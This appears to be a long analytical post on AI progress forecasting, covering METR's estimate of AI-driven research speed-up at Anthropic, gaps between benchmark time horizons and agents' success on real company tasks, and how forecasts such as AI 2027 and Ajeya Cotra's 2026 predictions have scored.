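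| Steeper line, no jump (METR) | 1.9 | 29 points | 56-fold |
| Jump and steeper line (dprkay) | 1.63 | 25 points | 32-fold |
| Jump and steeper line (Ord) | 1.4 | 22 points | 21-fold |
| Jump only | 1 | 16 points | 9-fold |

A jump alone no longer fits the data well. Zvi points out that the public models could support that reading, but the unreleased ones continue along the steeper line. dprkay agrees that METR has ruled out a jump alone. Epoch AI found both a jump and a faster trend when reasoning models arrived, so that combination would also have a precedent.

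METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and Rodriguez reports that nearly all versions gave a factor of about 2. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris adds that Anthropic redacted METR's main reason for its conclusion and left only the test scores. METR has said that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. METR's conclusion may well be right, but outsiders can't check it. The public evidence supports a lasting increase of between 1.4 and 2 times.

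*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, explains the increase differently. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by a similar factor, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. If so, coding agents aren't needed to explain Anthropic's speed-up, and they were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's.

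METR's estimate of AI's role allows for this in late 2025. It also allows for the possibility that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. The next year should help distinguish between these explanations. A company can't keep catching up once it has drawn level, so if Anthropic stays in front and keeps gaining 29 points a year, the industry record will rise faster than the roughly 15 points a year it has averaged since 2024.

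### Rising inputs

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano point out that faster progress doesn't prove that AI has made research more productive if Anthropic is also using more people and more computing power. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, one as the biggest cause of the speed-up and the other as one of the two biggest.

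Rising inputs can explain a steeper line only if they started to rise faster. If Anthropic had doubled its research staff every year since 2023, for example, that hiring would already have contributed to the old rate of 15.5 points a year, and continuing it at the same pace would not make the line steeper. METR uses this reasoning for training compute, whose growth did not accelerate. Rodriguez reports a weaker answer for hiring, new data and research breakthroughs, which is that they may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. Readers can't check this for hiring because the headcount figures are redacted.

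A forecast must account for the level of inputs even if AI caused the whole acceleration, because the trend will flatten if inputs stop growing. Spending on AI use is the clearest example. By dprkay's reading of a chart published by OpenAI, daily spending by its researchers at the 90th percentile of use doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500 each. If that spending kept doubling every 36 days, one such researcher's AI use would cost more than $8 million a day a year later. Even if the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of the listed price, as dprkay supposes, the company can afford only a few more doublings.

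### Perceived and measured speed

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. In March 2026 the company polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent claimed to produce about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

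Going from 4 to 12 in seven months implies a doubling time of 4.4 months, but the two polls asked different people in different ways. One figure is a median and the other seems to be a mean, which a few enthusiasts can raise. In an earlier Anthropic system card, which wunan discusses, the same group had a median of 2 and a mean of more than 3.

METR calls the October answers very weak evidence because employees gave them with little effort and because a gain for one person isn't a gain for the company. In a May 2026 review of an earlier staff survey, METR (2026) had objected to the sample size, the coarse questions, the framing and how inaccurately people tend to answer such questions. The claims may still be consistent with the index. By Amdahl's law, making half of the company's work 12 times faster would make the whole 1.85 times faster. The baselines also differ, because employees compared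 their work with what they would do without AI, while METR compared 2026 with a period when staff already used it.

METR's doubts date back to a trial it ran. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether AI was allowed. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. But they took 19% longer with AI. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when they were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

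The slowdown is out of date, because the programmers used models from early 2025 that were far weaker than those of 2026. The gap between felt and measured speed may have persisted, but nobody knows its present size, so dividing Anthropic's 12 by 1.5 would be only a guess.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, but in February METR (2026) explained why it could no longer trust the design. The returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI and the new ones about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. The larger problem was that people avoided the trial, or withheld particular tasks, because they did not want to work without AI. Withholding tasks can make the measured speed-up too small. For example, if AI makes five of a programmer's ten two-hour tasks four times faster and doesn't help with the rest, the ten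 tasks take 20 hours without AI and 12.5 with it, a speed-up of 1.6. If the programmer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining six take 12 hours without AI and 10.5 with it, and the measured speed-up is only 1.14.

METR concluded that the true gain could be much higher among the people and tasks missing from its data, and began redesigning the study. In *METR’s developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) doubts that a controlled experiment is still practical when everyone uses AI. He also notes that individual tasks in open-source projects are a narrow part of software work, which mostly involves teams and organisations.

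*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2026) compared about 800 open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with similar projects that did not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated quality checks rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 40%, and both increases lasted. The paper attributes part of the later slowdown to the added warnings and complexity. The tools were older than today's agents, so the size of the effect may be out of date, but the study still shows that a speed-up measured in the first month may not last.

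Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) similarly found that gains in coding shrank before software reached users. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. By Amdahl's law, a 2.8-fold speed-up in coding would increase releases by 30% if coding were a little over a third of the work of producing one. Testing, coordination and deciding what to build could account for the rest of the work. Users' limited time for new software may also have held back downloads.

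### What would have to stay constant

The best measure to extrapolate is the time a complete process takes, such as going from choosing a research idea to having trained a better model. That time includes review, failed experiments and waiting for computers, all of which the 52-fold figure leaves out. METR's comparison of growth rates comes closest to measuring this, but it relies on tests that a computer can mark easily, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

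Only one such speed-up has been measured so far. The estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 came from the same line with different models included, so they don't show that the speed-up is growing. Rodriguez imagines two years of progress taking one year, then six months, three months and six weeks. If the halving continued, as in Yudkowsky's singularity argument, progress would become infinite two years after the series began. One measured speed-up is too little evidence for such a series. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident in this conclusion.

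A useful series of speed-up measurements would need the same kind of project at every date, with the same standard of quality and the same comparison, either no AI or one particular older model. The number of researchers and their computing budget would have to stay constant, or the forecaster would have to correct for their growth. The speed-up can't keep doubling if AI accelerates only a fixed share of the work. By Amdahl's law, an overall speed-up of 2 requires AI to accelerate at least half of the original work, 4 requires at least 75%, and 8 requires at least 87.5%.

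For now, a forecaster can more safely extend Anthropic's index than any of the multiples. If the index keeps rising at 1.4 to 2 times its old rate, it should gain about 22 to 31 points in a year, as long as hiring, computing power and spending on AI use keep growing as they have.

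## Success on real work compared with the test trend

METR's time horizons and the benchmark indexes all come from tasks written for tests. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often their AI agents complete tasks that staff give them as part of everyday work. The writer and investor Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, calculated that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are 33 times shorter at OpenAI, and 41 times shorter at Google, than the test trend implies. He also argues that the gap is growing. There is good evidence for a large gap, though its size depends on how one measures task length. If the gap stays constant, the milestones that forecasts predict will arrive about a year and a half later. The delay would be longer if the gap is growing, but the evidence for that is weaker.

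### How OpenAI judged its agents

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) covers January to July. OpenAI took the tasks that its research staff gave to coding agents and sorted them by the estimated time a person would need. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 people.

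Leaving out uncertain outcomes makes the sample less typical of real work. A task with a clear result is probably easier than one where colleagues might disagree about whether it is finished, so even these figures overrepresent the kind of work that tests cover.

The September figures also include successes in which a person helped. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, while METR's test agents work alone. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

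A follow-up of 18 November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), gives estimated success rates for agents working on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The second and fourth rows below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, and the others come from OpenAI.

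| Kind of task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

A success rate of 46% is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would complete the same tasks. METR's human testers succeeded in about half of their attempts at its longer tasks, although they often failed for reasons that had little to do with difficulty. OpenAI's researchers value the agents despite the failures. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

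### Naam's 16 minutes and 9 minutes

Naam estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. It covers a single period, so it can't show growth. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

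For the test trend, he used the rule that a five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index doubles the time horizon. His figures imply that he expected horizons of about 9 hours (33 times 16 minutes) and 6 hours (41 times 9 minutes) from the tests. He finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated real-world task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

The 33-fold gap is therefore a ratio between an adjusted figure and an estimate from a rule that can be off by a factor of two. The gap is still large in a more direct comparison. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours, 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, whose staff had newer models by October.

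OpenAI's two October percentages allow a rough check. If the two groups of tasks are placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, METR's success curve drawn through them gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam is partly luck, because this calculation ignores impossible tasks. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, the 50% horizon would be 3 hours and the 80% horizon would be 26 minutes.

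The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate, where GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tests is about 40 hours, or 18 times the 2.2 hours from the rough fit.

Anthropic has not published comparable data, and Naam criticises it for this. It instead reports the share of its AI research work that Claude "leads", which was 26% in August. According to Infobae, "leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and none of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without supervision. The percentage can't be converted into a task length.

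### Whose time, and who estimates it

Some of the gap may arise because METR and OpenAI measure human time differently. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for such a specialist, its 16-minute task could take 160 minutes on METR's scale, which would reduce the gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold. But OpenAI's September post refers only to the time "a human" would take, so the right correction could be anywhere from none to tenfold.

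Errors in the estimated task times also distort the measured horizon, especially at 80%. An agent that completes every task under an hour and fails every longer one has a true 80% horizon of an hour. But if a quarter of the tasks labelled as 15 minutes really take more than an hour, the agent succeeds on only 75% of that group, and its measured 80% horizon is below 15 minutes. Overestimated times make the agent look better on long tasks. Both kinds of error flatten the measured curve, which can shorten the 80% horizon a lot without moving the 50% horizon much.

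These corrections could explain most of Naam's 33-fold gap, but probably not all of it. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

### A constant gap and a widening one

Suppose that the test horizon is always G times as long as the real-work horizon, and that both double every T months. Real work then reaches any given length later than the tests by

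delay = T · log₂ G

With T = 3.6 months, METR's doubling time from November, the delay is 18 months for G = 33 and 19 months for G = 41. Naam concedes that exponential growth soon makes up for gaps like these.

But if the real-work horizon doubles more slowly than the test horizon, the delay between them keeps growing, and the test trend can't be used to predict when real work will reach a given length. The table shows when the real-work 80% horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours, starting from 16 minutes in October 2026. This takes 9.3 doublings. The test horizon, starting from 9 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, would get there in January 2028.

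| Doubling time on real work | Gap between tests and real work | Reaches one working month |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | stays at 33-fold | July 2029 |
| 5 months | doubles every 13 months | August 2030 |
| 19 months | doubles every 4.4 months | 2041 |

Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the test trend predicts. OpenAI's published percentages also support this, but how strongly depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. For March, the same rough fit gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. By October the 50% horizon had grown 2.6-fold, a doubling time of 5 months, and the 80% horizon only 1.3-fold, a doubling time of 19 months (last two rows of the table).

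The 19-month doubling time shouldn't be taken literally. If agents had completed 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes and its doubling time 6 months. If they had completed 38%, the horizon would have been under 7 minutes, shorter than in March. Doing better on long tasks shortens the 80% horizon because it flattens the fitted curve. In his January note for METR, Thomas Kwa warned about the same effect in METR's data, where a two-parameter curve can't fit the top and bottom of the range separately. Naam's estimate is more reliable if it comes mostly from short tasks that agents actually complete 80% of the time, but he is still comparing growth over only four months.

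The 50% figures are less fragile. In the example above, the 50% horizon would have been between 2.0 and 2.3 hours in all three cases. A doubling time of 5 months is slower than METR's 3.6 months, and slower than OpenAI's own test results suggest. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is a doubling every 3.7 months by the five-point rule. The gap may therefore be widening at 50% too, though slowly enough that a few more months of data could reverse the finding.

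### What researchers choose to delegate

Changes in the mix of tasks could make this growth look larger or smaller than it is. Infobae reports that OpenAI warned some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Every model gets the same tasks in a test, but employees will give an agent different work as they learn what it can do.

The mix of delegated tasks could change the overall success rate considerably, even if the agents stayed the same. At OpenAI's own success rates, agents would succeed on 52% of tasks if half were monitoring and half were writing code to run finished models. The same agents would succeed on 66% if three-quarters of the tasks were monitoring, and on 39% if one-quarter were. For comparison, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by 23 percentage points between March and October.

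Between January and August, researchers' use of agents grew notably for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in November. That shift would make progress look faster than it was. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would make progress look slower. Sorting tasks by estimated length removes only part of this distortion, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

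Agent time also increased. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports an 11-fold rise, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher each day, and Infobae dates the lower figure to May. If researchers let several agents try the same task, success could rise without better models.

OpenAI also revised its method between the two reports, so a forecaster shouldn't treat September's figures and November's as one series. The November report includes its own figures for March, though, so comparing March with October is safer. The best check would be to save a random sample of real tasks from one month, with the original files and instructions, and run every later model on it. That would keep the mix of tasks constant, though the sample would gradually become less typical of what researchers do.

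### Why test tasks are easier

METR had expected a gap. Its original paper lists five "systematic differences" between its tasks and real ones, and Witkin quotes from that list. A computer has to mark every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgments. The AI never has to cooperate or compete with others. Few tasks require using a limited resource efficiently, and few penalize mistakes. Launching a training run at OpenAI takes scarce computing power, and a mistake can waste a lot of it. That may be one reason agents are so much worse at launching runs than at monitoring them.

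Kwa adds that METR's tasks need little background knowledge. On a project with a long history, an employee who knows the history works faster, so the task counts as shorter, while an agent that doesn't know it is more likely to fail. Both effects can widen the gap between success on tests and success on real work. Lee points out that people at work sometimes don't know what task needs doing, or disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. A test has to define the task and the standard for success in advance.

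METR rated the "messiness" of its tasks from 0 to 16 to test whether such differences affect the trend. Second Thoughts reports that progress was fairly consistent across levels of messiness. This supports a constant gap, in which agents do worse on messy tasks but improve on them at the same rate. But the average rating was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while METR would rate "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15. The result therefore gives little evidence about the messiest half of the scale, where much of research belongs.

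The way companies train models is a reason to expect the gap between test scores and success on real work to widen. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so it has improved coding and mathematics more than work whose results are unclear or take months to appear. Kwa notes that any task a computer can mark can also become a training exercise. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, test designers therefore have to build more realistic tasks than the ones AI companies use for training, which he calls hard. The gap may stay constant if skills from these exercises transfer well to other work. Otherwise, more of this training will raise test scores faster than success at work.

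METR's finding that longer tasks are harder for AI may not hold for every collection of tasks. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance programming jobs with known prices, and a higher price should usually mean more hours of work. But Kwa reports that price didn't correlate with a model's success rate, and that he still doesn't know why.

### From mathematics to making coffee

A horizon measured on one kind of work can greatly overstate or understate the horizon for another. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but much shorter ones for tasks that depend on reading a screen, partly because the models perceive images poorly. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

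The screen-reading gap, a factor of 40 to 100, is larger than most of Naam's. It equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 19 to 24 months at 3.6 months each, if the horizons in both fields grow at the same rate. That is a big assumption, because a single improvement, such as better vision, could close much of the gap at once. A job that combines several kinds of work is also limited by the kind the agent does worst. An agent that can write a program but can't operate the customer's screen to install it still needs a person to finish the job.

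Kwa thinks that forecasts of the effects of a horizon of months or years are especially uncertain. Most projects of that length involve other people, while METR's tasks are self-contained. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could complete the project without help. METR's tests can't distinguish between these possibilities, because none of them involved repeated interaction with a person.

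He still stands by the long-run growth rate, but it describes software and research tasks. OpenAI's data are among the first that could show whether it also holds for other work.

### METR's judgment tasks

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues also covers work that needs judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR researchers, who know what a useful design looks like because this is part of METR's own work, scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

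Models have still improved at this task. A year earlier, METR had rated their designs "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Presumably a design can barely pass and still not be one METR would want to use.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used a similar task in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, taken from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which METR describes as a dataset of arguments with ratings. A program can mark such a task by comparing a model's scores with the existing ratings, but the marks are only as reliable as those ratings. If two careful readers disagree about an argument, a model that disagrees with one of them hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

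Neither result supports a doubling time, because "clearly below" and "borderline above" are places on an ordinal scale, and the steps between places may differ in size. METR could time people designing evaluations and convert the results into hours, but a quick design may be better than a slow one, which would make time a poor measure of difficulty. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

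The results fit what OpenAI's researchers told the company, which was that people had come up with most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. However, some researchers working on the early stages of training had developed ideas for the second model in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that his idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Agents may therefore help people make judgments before they can be trusted to make them on their own, and a test that requires them to produce a complete design alone would not measure that help.

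### What a 50% success rate is worth

Marcus objects that a model fails half of its attempts at tasks as long as its 50% horizon, which would be true even if the test were perfectly realistic. He adds that a model with a 16-hour horizon on software tasks can't necessarily do most things a person can do in 16 hours, such as watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

How much reliability matters depends on the cost of finding and fixing a failure. Suppose a person paid $100 an hour needs four hours for a task, so doing it by hand costs $400. An AI attempt costs $20, and if it fails, the person does the whole task. With a success rate p, the expected cost in dollars is

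20 + cost of checking + (1 − p) · 400

If nobody checks the work, the last term becomes (1 − p) times the damage from an unnoticed mistake. We take that damage to be $5,000 and, for simplicity, assume the person never makes mistakes.

| | 50% success | 80% success | 98% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking takes 30 minutes | $270 | $150 | $78 |
| Checking takes 3 hours | $520 | $400 | $328 |
| Nobody checks | $2,520 | $1,020 | $120 |

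An agent that fails half the time saves a third of the cost when checking its work is quick. To break even, it has to succeed 80% of the time when checking takes three hours, and about 92% of the time when nobody checks. Kwa similarly writes that some tasks, where mistakes are costly or hard to detect, need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating.

Errors also accumulate when an agent has to do several tasks in a row without correction. If a project requires ten such tasks to all succeed, and their outcomes are independent, an agent with a 50% success rate on each task completes the project about 0.1% of the time, one with 80% about 11% of the time, and one with 98% about 82% of the time.

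Marcus is therefore right that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to unsupervised work, but it is more useful for work that someone can check quickly, such as making a program run faster while still passing its tests. OpenAI's research falls between these two cases. TechRadar reports that agents there often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

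Kwa estimates that to publish a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. To convert a horizon into time saved, METR would also need to know how long people spend giving instructions, waiting, and checking and fixing the results. Kwa suggests getting this information from screen recordings or the logs of coding tools.

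## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 that have been scored

Enough AI forecasts have now come due to check how well extrapolation has worked. Most forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, task length and company revenue. *AI 2027*, which assumed that AI would soon speed up its own development, somewhat overestimated progress on most measures but underestimated revenue. Nearly all of these forecasts are about things that are easy to count, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well anyone can predict AI's effects on ordinary work.

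### The 2021 forecasts for MATH

Forecasters were underestimating benchmark scores in 2021, when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for school students. The best models scored about 7%. The researchers calculated that if scores kept rising with model size as they had, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, which is far too many to be practical.

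Jacob Steinhardt, one of the benchmark's creators, commissioned forecasts of future scores from the company Hypermind. Its forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025, and Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high. But his *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022.

Google's Minerva had 540 billion parameters. The trend in model size failed because Google changed the method. It trained the model further on scientific and mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common of many answers. Hypermind's forecasters expected faster progress than the trend implied, but still greatly underestimated it.

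### How *AI 2027* has done

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, with forecasts for benchmarks, task length, revenue and computing power. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, compared the forecasts for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

OpenAI's valuation shows how such a pace works. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario has valuations of $500 billion two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took six months to get there, which is a third of the predicted pace. A pace can also be used to adjust later dates:

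adjusted date = start + (scenario date − start)/pace

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

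The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems from open-source projects, was much too high. In the scenario, the best score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the leading model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 74.5%. Participants in a separate forecasting survey also overestimated progress, predicting 88% for the end of 2025, when the actual result was 81%.

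The accuracy of the task-length forecast depends on which curve is used to score it. In August 2025, in *tdko's Shortform*, the forum commenter tdko (2025) interpreted the scenario's graph as predicting an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, so reaching four hours would take a nearly tenfold increase. tdko called GPT-5's score strong evidence against the scenario's superexponential model. No model reached four hours that year, but Claude Mythos Preview did the following spring, about four months later than forecast.

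Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that the original graph contained an error. They estimate that progress was 0.66 times as fast as the graph's published curve, but 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the underlying model at the scenario's speed. Grading the published curve is fairer because that is what readers saw.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives a pace of 58 to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

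In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90%. Part of the increase may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, on which the scenario had done badly. But AI companies' revenue had also moved ahead of the scenario. The scenario has the largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

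The scenario's political and social predictions were less accurate. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the scenario's account of coding automation in early 2026 very accurate, but the scenario also has the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen. The largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey chosen to measure it.

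Second Thoughts made the more basic objection that the 65% figure mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centres. AI's speed-up of software research, which drives everything else in the scenario, was only 17% of the predicted amount. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Higher revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't show that AI speeds up research. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute the shortfall mainly to their starting point, since they now think they overestimated how much AI helped in early 2025.

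### From time horizons to speed-ups

The project's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. Its December 2025 model put the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, years later than the scenario had. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027, Lifland's was January 2030 and Halstead's was January 2029. All three used the same model, so most of the difference comes from their own judgment.

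In August they also reduced their reliance on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have. Their preferred method starts from the coding speed-up u, which is 1 when AI makes no difference, and assumes that u − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. Then u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

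log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings

or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is based partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees reported that their coding speed-up had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. This means u − 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time because Mythos Preview was above the usual trend and because he gave weight to colleagues who thought growth was slower. If employees always exaggerate u − 1 by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected, but the estimate of the current speed-up is too high and the predicted date is too early.

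### The update of November 2026

In November the estimated research speed-up went from well behind the *AI 2027* scenario to ahead of it. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive of the three, their August model had given this less than a 4% chance. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

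The update's authors all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They mean roughly an AI that a company would choose to rely on alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo previously gave even odds of one before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030.

They reach similar dates in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
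|---|---|
| Runs of the project's model that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgment about which ideas to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-ups that employees report | mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker support than it seems, because most of the methods depend on information from Anthropic and a bias in that information could affect several of them at once. The first date moves later if the runs must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May.

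The comparison with *AI 2027* depends on METR being right. Its authors say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion. The redactions in METR's report are a bigger problem. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as wanting "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence."

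In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks people who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months earlier. It is too early to count METR's estimate as a clear failure for the August model or a clear success for *AI 2027*, because outsiders cannot yet check it.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

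On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest, at about five hours. As she explains on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She thought growth might have sped up, so she set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

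In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. By early March Cotra considered her forecast much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

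Her January forecast was low mainly because she stayed close to the older trend. About 400 days separated the release of Opus 4.5 from the end of 2026. Over that period, a five-hour time horizon would grow to 21 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 42 hours with 131 days and 113 hours with 89 days. METR published the two faster rates later in January.

GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours in September was already at the top of the range she had given in January. If the record kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would be about 85 hours at the end of December, a little below her March guess. An exact comparison is difficult because METR changed its task suite.

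Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will remain a useful measure at such lengths. People usually divide a month-long project into smaller jobs, which they can hardly do with an hour of debugging. An AI that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of almost any length if other AIs managed the work. She expects this to work only partly, because someone still has to understand how the pieces fit together.

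She had also made forecasts about ten tasks, two in each of five fields. In each field, she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. In August she scored these forecasts in another post on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Field | Easier task | By 13 August | Harder task | By 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | *Pokémon*, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | *Slay the Spire 2*, as well as a top player after 50 hours | Not done |
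| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute video | Close | A ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
| Designing games | A simple visual novel lasting two hours | Probably done | An excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | A paper good enough for a top journal | Arguably done |

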